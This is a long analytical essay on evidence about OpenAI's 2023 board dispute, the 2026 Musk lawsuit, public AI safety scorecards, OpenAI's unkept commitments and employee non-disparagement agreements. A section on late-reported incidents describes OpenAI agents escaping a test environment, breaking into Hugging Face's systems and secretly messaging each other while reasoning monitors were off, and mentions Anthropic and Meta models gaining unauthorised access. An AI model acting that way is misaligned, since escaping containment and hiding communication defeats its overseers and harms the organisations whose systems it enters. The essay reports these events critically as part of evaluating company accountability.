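The 2026 trial didn't test WilmerHale's review. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, asked the judge to exclude the firm's findings, arguing in part that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California who heard the case, let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling jurors that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation. She reasoned that admitting more would require a "mini-trial" on the investigation itself, and she saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results. An evaluator who gives the summary a lot of weight is therefore relying on a document that no opposing lawyer has been able to challenge before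 a jury.

### The former directors reply

In May 2024, Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, published an article in *The Economist*. They wrote that his long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, and that senior leaders had privately told the board of "a toxic culture of lying." They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the review's conclusion. Toner gave further examples on the podcast. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

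Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine within days. They rejected the former directors' claims, pointed out that Toner and McCauley had both given evidence to WilmerHale, and said they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They also wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing him.

The exchange gave outsiders their first specific allegations, but not the documents to test them. The two pairs of directors were also arguing about different things. Toner and McCauley complained that Altman had been dishonest with the board, sometimes about safety procedures. That complaint could be true even if Taylor and Summers were right that no dangerous product had forced the board to act.

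Taylor and Summers had heard from both sides and seen far more evidence than any outsider, which counts in their favour. Their own experience of Altman is weaker evidence, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has strong reason to be open with the next board. By then they had also publicly committed themselves to him, as Toner and McCauley had to his removal.

### Evidence from the depositions

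Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had abandoned the nonprofit mission his donations had paid for. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). Early in 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. According to the newsletter Sources, they included parts of the depositions (sworn pre-trial interviews) of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley.

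Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025 changed the account most. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that his memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The independent directors had asked him to write it, with the request probably coming from Adam D'Angelo, and he thought the board should dismiss Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

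This made it hard to argue that the directors had acted on a whim, but the deposition also exposed weaknesses in their evidence. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had also relied on her when he wrote that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked with Lightcap. Altman maintains that Y Combinator didn't fire him. Sutskever hadn't spoken to the other people named in the memo either, and when asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

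One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of sending the model GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's deployment safety board. Sutskever hadn't asked Kwon, and he admitted he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he had thought he did. He had not learned anything that changed his view of the episode, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He called the process that led to the dismissal rushed and blamed the inexperience of OpenAI's directors.

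The allegation about Kwon also shows that OpenAI separates safety from trust too sharply. If the allegation is true, Altman was dishonest about a safety procedure. WilmerHale could accurately classify the directors' worry as a loss of trust and still leave readers of the summary with too little idea of what the distrust was about.

In the same deposition, the lawyers for each side drew out different evidence. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, focused on the accusation of lying and Sutskever's wish to see Altman dismissed. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, focused on the reliance on unchecked hearsay and the rushed process. She also asked about a proposal, made a day or two after the dismissal, for OpenAI to merge with its competitor Anthropic and let Anthropic's leaders take over. The talks ended quickly. Sutskever recalled that he opposed the proposal and that the other directors were much more supportive,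 Toner most of all.

Eddy then asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant had come with a seat on OpenAI's board, and about that funder's family ties to Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed what he could, but his knowledge of the connections was vague. The merger proposal surfaced after the vote, so it is poor evidence of why the directors voted as they did. The testimony therefore gives only weak support to the conclusion that they were serving a competitor, even though the sequence of questions suggests it.

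The version of the transcript posted online also has large gaps. It breaks off at page 169, just after Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman, and resumes at page 300.

### The New Yorker investigation

Farrow and Marantz published their investigation on 6 April 2026. They had spoken to more than a hundred people, interviewed Altman repeatedly, and obtained Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the journalists' description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

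The investigation gave the best answer so far to the question of what Sutskever had seen. Marantz told WNYC Studios that there is "not one smoking gun" but many small episodes that convinced Sutskever and others they couldn't trust Altman with such powerful technology. This helps explain why the 2023 announcement gave so little detail, since a pattern of small deceptions is hard to convey in a sentence. It also makes the charge hard to refute, because Altman could rebut several of the episodes without disproving the pattern.

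Farrow and Marantz were more sympathetic to Altman than many of their sources were. Farrow thought him less Machiavellian than his harshest critics do, and said he had begun to reckon with the consequences of trying to please everyone. The journalists also spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life, which people in the industry had repeated as common knowledge. They found no evidence for the claims and traced some of the material to Musk's intermediaries. An evaluator should therefore be careful about treating the number of Altman's accusers as proof.

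Accusers who share a source count for less than independent ones, and an account that only repeats what Murati said adds nothing to hers. But some accounts don't depend on her. Toner knew firsthand how the board had learned about ChatGPT, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Amodei, who now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, wrote in his own notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

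### The trial and the verdict

Most of what the witnesses said in court in May 2026 was already familiar. On 11 May, Sutskever repeated that Altman had shown a pattern of lying. Reuters reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. That is a stronger claim than he made in his deposition, where he said "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not seemed feasible. Toner testified that the board fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior," including problems with honesty, rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). In a video deposition, McCauley described "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (Lopatto, 2026).

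Murati's testimony, also on video, mattered more because so much of the memo had come from her. She now said under oath that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, so her evidence didn't only help the side attacking Altman.

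Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that Altman testified on 12 May to defend himself against the accusation that he "stole a charity." Musk's side also made him face the claims about his honesty, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). The directors had not given him such a hearing before they voted in 2023.

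On 18 May a nine-member jury decided unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final say, agreed and dismissed the case, WMOT (2026) reported. The three-year statute of limitations (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) barred Musk's main claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits. Musk said he would appeal.

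The verdict therefore doesn't vindicate Altman's conduct in 2023 or the directors' decision to dismiss him, and it doesn't even settle whether OpenAI betrayed its nonprofit mission. Even if Musk had won, the court would not have ruled on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

### How good is a lawsuit as a source?

A lawsuit can bring out evidence that nobody would volunteer. Sutskever sent his memo in a form meant to disappear, but because Musk sued, outsiders can read Sutskever's sworn account of it, which opposing lawyers tested. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, not the company, had the final say on what stayed secret, and in a pretrial order she largely denied two requests to seal filings.

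Lawyers can obtain only what they know to ask for. Sutskever had also sent the board a second memo, which criticized Brockman. Musk's lawyers learned at the deposition that a copy still existed, and Sutskever's lawyer told them they should have requested it earlier. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to produce it. Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order. If nobody had asked the right question at the deposition, the memo might have stayed in the lawyers' files. Even a successful demand only delivers a document to the other side and doesn't make it public.

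The evidence that parties seek also depends on what they are trying to win. The firing mattered to Musk mainly because it could make jurors distrust Altman. Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The lawsuit therefore produced much evidence about Altman's honesty and very little about other things an evaluator would want to know, such as whether the directors had considered a warning or a slower inquiry. Reading more of the trial record won't correct this bias, because the disclosure was selective by subject.

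The judge also applied the rules of evidence to exclude Hagey's article as hearsay, along with testimony that quoted it, although a careful historian would want to use it. She let Toner answer questions about the *Economist* article because Toner had helped to write it. Some exclusions hurt OpenAI, which couldn't tell jurors that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had declined to object to its restructuring. The rulings didn't consistently favour one side, but the excluded evidence may matter to someone asking a different question from the jury's.

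Almost every important witness had something to gain or lose. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and he owned a competing company. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers. Sutskever also runs a competing company, but he still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His lawyer told him not to reveal how much the interest was worth. These incentives conflicted, so an evaluator can't use them to decide which way to correct his testimony. His admissions about relying on hearsay are more credible than most of what he said, because they reflect badly on him.

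### Which early judgements changed?

The evidence most strongly contradicts the guess that the board fired Altman because of a frightening discovery. Toner, Sutskever and the WilmerHale summary all attribute the decision to distrust of Altman, and people on opposite sides of a bitter dispute had little reason to agree on this unless it was true. The evidence against the belief that the directors had no real reason to fire him is almost as strong. By November 2023 they had a long memo from the chief scientist, based largely on evidence from the chief technology officer, and at least some experience of their own.

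The claim that Altman was cleared was wrong from the start, and testimony in 2026 made it harder to defend. Criticism of the board's methods has also grown stronger. In 2024 it came from a review commissioned by the directors' successors, but since then Sutskever, who wanted Altman removed, has agreed that the process was rushed and that he failed to check what he was told. He also hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal, but they objected so strongly that the company was nearly lost.

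Several of the allegations remain unproven. WilmerHale's interview notes might show, for example, that Altman had reported Kwon's opinion accurately, which would remove one of the memo's more serious examples. But it is still fairly safe to conclude that the directors had grounds for distrust, because it would take many such corrections to show otherwise.

It is much harder to say whether the directors were wise to dismiss Altman when and how they did. If he would have suppressed any open inquiry, as they believed, their only option may have been to act in secret on incomplete evidence. Otherwise, a few weeks of interviews could have corrected the memo or given them a case that employees might have accepted. No document released so far shows what Altman would have done if the directors had confronted him first.

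## Do public scorecards measure whether AI companies keep their safety commitments?

AI companies' safety commitments are usually public from the day they are made, but outsiders can rarely see whether the companies keep them. Several groups have tried to find out with scorecards that rate companies against a list of practices. The scorers depend mainly on what the companies publish, so a low score can mean that a company neglects safety or only that it says little about what it does.

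### Three scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence from company documents, outside tests, journalism and its own survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in the areas they know best, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

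*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company discloses, such as the sources of its training data or its policy on whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each item separately, and companies could then correct or add to the evidence, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, to 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

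The third scorecard covers the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores companies on evidence published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

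| Scorecard | Evidence used | Treatment of an undisclosed practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Company documents, a survey, outside tests, journalism | Staff write "Not Mentioned" or similar, and each expert decides what to make of it |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company documents, and reports that companies write for the index | No point, unless the company names another party that holds the information or, in general, explains that a contract forbids disclosure |
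| White House study | Only what the company itself has published | Zero |

Under these rules, the same nondisclosure can lead to very different scores. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies zero for their commitment to protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute doesn't try to grade spending on this kind of security, because companies rarely disclose it. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would therefore get zero for that commitment from Wang and colleagues, but lose little on the institute's scorecard.

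The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and its experts disagreed about how to interpret a company's silence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F for governance, have published very little about how their staff can raise safety concerns. Some of the experts found "not much to evaluate," while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies.

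xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it stopped answering the survey. The experts also had complaints of substance, including reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexualised images of minors, so the grade doesn't show how much of the fall was due to silence.

Disclosure can also count against a company. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of new models. It said outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute then recommended that OpenAI examine the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that disclosed nothing on this point received only general criticism.

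The transparency index is different because Wan and colleagues designed it to measure openness, so a company that discloses nothing should score zero. Readers go wrong only if they treat it as a safety score. A company's score can change a lot without any change in how it builds its models. Between 2023 and 2024 the average rose from 37 to 58, and much of the increase came from companies publishing facts they had previously kept private, on about 17 indicators each. Several companies, for example, made clear that they used no human labour to create training data.

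The fall to 41 in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which helps run the index, gives better evidence that companies had become less open. The share that agreed to write a report for the index fell from 74% to 30%.

Scorers can also miss evidence that companies have published. For six companies that wrote no report, Wan's team searched for evidence and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information the team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the team found information the agent had missed on eight. A zero can therefore mean that a company doesn't follow a practice, follows it without disclosing it, or has described it on a page the scorers missed.

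### How a better company can score worse

Suppose a scorecard lists ten equally important safety practices. Company A follows eight of them but publishes evidence for only four. Company B follows six and publishes evidence for all of them. If scorers give one point for each practice they can confirm, B scores 60% and A scores 40%, although A does more for safety.

| Company | Practices followed | Practices published | Score | Lowest and highest possible true rates |
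|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 40% | 40% to 100% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 60% | 60% to 100% |

The last column gives the bounds for a reader who believes the published evidence and knows nothing about the other practices. The two ranges overlap, so the reader can't tell which company is better. If B admitted that it doesn't follow the other four practices, its range would shrink to 60%. That would be useful to know, but B would earn no extra points for disclosing it.

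Company A can gain a point by publishing evidence of one more practice it already follows. If it kept publishing evidence of only half its practices, it would have to adopt two new ones to gain the same point, which is usually much more work.

The same bounds apply to the White House study. If the published evidence is accurate, OpenAI satisfied between 83% and 100% of the indicators and Apple between 13% and 100%. The scores alone don't prove that OpenAI kept more of its commitments. It probably did, if only because Apple signed in July 2024, a year after OpenAI and five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

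Scorers could avoid the confusion by reporting separately what share of its commitments each company has shown it keeps, what share it is known to have broken, and what share outsiders can't tell either way. Wang and colleagues have made this easier by releasing their evidence and reasoning for all 480 judgements, so other researchers can score the companies differently.

### Should a promise that nobody can check earn credit?

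Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept commitments without publishing any evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public. They still think it is fair to score companies on what they disclose, because the companies made high-profile public promises and have said they support transparency. They also argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security or finances. For each indicator on protecting model weights, for example, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so others could presumably disclose as much.

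This is a good reason to withhold credit. A promise meant to reassure the public does little good if nobody can check it, and a scorer who gave companies the benefit of the doubt would reward those that published least. But withholding credit doesn't mean the scorer found a breach. The study's title asks whether companies make good on their commitments, and many readers who see 13% next to Apple's name will take that score as the answer.

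Scoring companies on disclosure also encourages them to publish statements that take little effort. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency, although it wasn't clear that members shared information about risks there. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the 16 develop models that produce either. The researchers gave Meta a point on child protection for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, because they had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them.

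The Future of Life Institute's experts were more sceptical of such gestures, but still gave four companies with no safety framework of their own slightly better grades for signing shared commitments. One expert called these commitments "generic and used only as a reference."

Statements that are easy to make still have some value, because outsiders can hold a company to them later. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this finding as the main news in the report. The finding is also one of the institute's best supported, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. The comparison can't show whether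 any of the four would have paused under the old wording.

### Safety tests before and after safeguards

The result of a safety test also depends on which version of the model the company tests. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters that block harmful questions and answers. Testing the model before adding these safeguards shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting around them. Testing it afterwards shows how well the safeguards work against the methods the testers tried.

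Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI reviewed what six companies had published about their models. They found that companies rarely reported safety tests from both before and after mitigations were applied (*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, 2025).

| Company | Models | Tests before safeguards | Tests after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Reported | Reported |
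| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported | Not reported |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2 | Not reported | Brief results only |
| DeepSeek | V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

A reader who sees only the later tests will think a model harmless if it refuses every dangerous request, even if it could explain how to make a weapon to anyone who gets past the refusals. This was a practical concern with Gemini 1.5 because Google let customers further train two of the models on data of their choice, which made it easy to remove the safeguards. The published tests were therefore little evidence of what those customers could make the models do.

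Because Anthropic reported only the earlier tests, readers could learn whether Claude had crossed certain danger thresholds but not how reliably the finished product refused to help. Those tests were also hard to interpret, because Anthropic ran them on a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often that version still refused. Meta published only one sentence about its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, saying that it had found no meaningful help for attackers.

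Outside testers couldn't fill the gap in the public record, because they mostly had access only to finished models. A yes-or-no scorecard can't fill it either if it records only whether a company reports safety tests, as one of the White House indicators does. A company with a dangerous model and good safeguards can earn the point by reporting whichever test results look better.

Reporting has improved since then, at least among the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets show that Meta now reports that its Muse Spark model reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that the remaining risk with safeguards was "moderate or lower." Anthropic and OpenAI also describe tests on model versions that refuse fewer requests. But the entries on biological and cyber risks for DeepSeek's V4 still read "Not Mentioned."

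### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Some broken or doubtful commitments have become public through people the companies didn't choose. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute is processing power, which researchers need for large experiments.

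OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. In May 2024, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in which about six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%. They also said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. A few days earlier, Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had written publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute." Altman and Brockman had replied by thanking him and promising to keep raising the standard of the company's safety work. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

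According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," when the journalists asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

Even these figures don't quite prove a breach, because OpenAI never said how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team should have received about 4% in the ten months before OpenAI dissolved it, at least twice the reported share. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, 1% to 2% was on schedule. But once OpenAI closed the team, the team could no longer receive the rest, so OpenAI didn't keep the pledge on any reading, unless it gave the computing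 power to similar work elsewhere in the company.

The percentages may also have different bases. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and its total has grown since. If the later figure of 1% to 2% is a share of the larger total, the team received the equivalent of a larger percentage of the original amount. OpenAI's allocation records would show how much it received. One of the transparency index's indicators covers how companies divide computing power among their teams, but OpenAI earned at most three of the 34 points in that part of the index.

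Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, so they couldn't take Kahn's article into account, although it appeared seven months before their cut-off date. The superalignment pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments, but advancing AI safety research was. OpenAI earned the point for that commitment but not the one for empowering its trust and safety teams.

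### An early release in India

According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman hadn't told OpenAI's board, which learned of the release from others.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described the episode to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that its test in India had used an OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board it shared with OpenAI hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft's first answer may have been an honest mistake, but anyone who relied on it would have concluded that nothing had gone wrong. Scoring companies only on their own statements is therefore risky,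 particularly when one company builds a model and another releases it.

The test was small, and nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. It is better evidence about whether the two companies followed their own procedure than about how dangerous the model was.

### Incidents that companies reported late

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI researchers later revealed that its AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since 12 May, ten weeks before the disclosure. According to a timeline by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, one team noticed the messages in May but didn't understand them. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the running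 test but advised that stopping the test "was not required." One employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while."

OpenAI has admitted that the systems that monitor its models' written reasoning weren't running during these tests, and it has promised new safeguards. Part of the delay may be innocent, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't recognised. But OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement. If the victim had been less open, outsiders might have learned of the attack much later.

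Late disclosure of incidents can quickly make a scorecard out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, three weeks after the agents started exchanging messages. Its July report named OpenAI the leader in assessing risks, crediting its wide range of tests and its use of outside testers. The experts could hardly have known about the message board, and OpenAI's testing may still have been broader than its competitors'. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being accidentally left in environments that weren't properly closed off.

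### Delays that nobody announced

The public record also leaves out things that companies did well. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more information had held up a release, and that nobody had resisted.

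Outsiders might never have heard of these delays if Musk hadn't sued. They still don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or how many it reviewed in all. Kolter has an interest in making the committee look effective, but he testified under oath, and colleagues could have contradicted him.

Companies may keep such delays quiet for security or competitive reasons, or to avoid worrying investors, and a successful delay leaves no accident for journalists to investigate. The scorecards mostly miss these delays too, because they focus on released models. The Future of Life Institute assesses tests for dangerous abilities only for public releases, because companies disclose too little about the models they use internally. A company that kept a dangerous model off the market for a year would get no direct credit in that assessment.

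Evaluators shouldn't assume that companies exercise much restraint they don't report. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons can often say so without giving technical details, and doing so usually makes it look responsible. It may even describe an ordinary engineering delay as caution. Companies are probably more likely to disclose restraint than a failed safety test, though nobody has measured how often they disclose either.

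### Has OpenAI kept its restructuring promises?

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission alongside its duties to shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI was keeping to them. The group considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public," but it credits OpenAI with some progress and often says that it lacks evidence.

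| Promise | Public evidence by September 2026 | What outsiders still didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Directors will consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions | Almost none about how they decide | Whether commercial interests affected any decision |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can delay or stop releases | Kolter's testimony | Which releases it delayed, and why |
| The company will give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company | Whether such staff exist |
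| At least one director besides Kolter will sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year | None named after ten months | Whether OpenAI would meet the deadline |
| The company will report each year on its mission | First report not yet due | What it would contain |

The missing director was the only clear public fact, and OpenAI still had until late October to appoint one. The lack of visible oversight staff is weaker evidence. The nonprofit would probably have announced them, as it has other appointments, but a few employees supporting a committee could easily go unnoticed.

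The assessment is more reliable where it compares OpenAI's published documents. In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will update the framework before any model reaches a "critical" level of danger. By September it had classed a forthcoming model, Astra, as critical for cyberattacks but had not made the update. It had announced in August that it would revise the framework and slow some of its training in the meantime.

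The group also criticises OpenAI for not having changed the framework since April 2025, although OpenAI promises to review it at least once a year. OpenAI could have kept that promise by reviewing the framework privately and leaving it unchanged. But a careful review seems unlikely, because the text still described a corporate structure that no longer existed.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with Californian and European rules. The original framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says that it "may solicit and obtain input." The new document also mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, whereas the original includes those it uses internally. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the narrower promises but not the broader ones. It may just have wanted a document that matched the law, but a scorer who gave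 equal credit for every published promise would miss these differences.

Outsiders can't read the full text of some promises in the restructuring agreements. OpenAI hasn't published the contract wording that defines a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the committee has the power to stop. If the committee did nothing while the agents were exchanging messages in May and June, it may have failed to use its authority, it may not have been told about them, or it may have had no authority over internal tests.

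## Whose testimony is missing, and why?

Much of what outsiders know about how AI companies behave in private comes from people who have worked there. Daniel Kokotajlo revealed the early release in India, for example, and Jan Leike disclosed that his team had struggled to get computing power. Thousands of others have worked at the same companies and said nothing in public. Many probably had nothing to report or didn't want the attention. But until May 2024, some of OpenAI's former staff kept quiet because they had signed non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company.

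### OpenAI's exit agreement

The agreement OpenAI gave departing employees forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed this in an article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought a typical stake was probably worth millions of dollars, according to Futurism.

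Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for such a promise. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. One of its exit letters gave them 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their equity.

Because of the secrecy clause, the agreement could become public only if someone refused to sign it, broke it or leaked it. Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, and said publicly that he had given up a large sum by refusing.

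After Piper's article appeared, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Piper then published leaked documents containing the threat, signed by Altman and other senior executives. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he lied. The fact that OpenAI never carried out the threat is also little comfort, because it had no need to if nearly everyone signed and kept quiet.

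OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, except where the clauses bound both sides. Ordinary confidentiality terms still applied, so former staff could now criticize OpenAI but could not disclose the confidential evidence behind their criticism, such as test results.

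Readers can discount a former employee's silence only if they know that a contract forbids criticism. Before May 2024, outsiders could easily take the silence of former OpenAI staff as a sign that they were content. They could also misread a bland remark from a former employee who had gone on to advise on AI policy, because they had no way of knowing that a contract ruled out anything harsher.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged this on the forum LessWrong in July 2024, after another user raised the subject. He wrote that Anthropic was removing the terms, that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Nobody has reported that Anthropic threatened to take back vested equity. Much less is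 public about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If any of them had used a secrecy clause like OpenAI's, outsiders might well not have heard of it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They wanted AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

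The signers asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate public criticism as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets. Their most ambitious request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

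Seven of the 13 gave their names. None of those seven still worked at OpenAI, while all four signers who did were anonymous.

The letter's organisers disappointed readers who had hoped for details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, about the early release in India, which Microsoft at first denied. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other signers had few specific complaints or many that confidentiality terms kept them from describing.

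The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, 2024). In a letter released by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, senators then asked Altman about the agreements. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such policies itself.

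### Whom may an employee tell?

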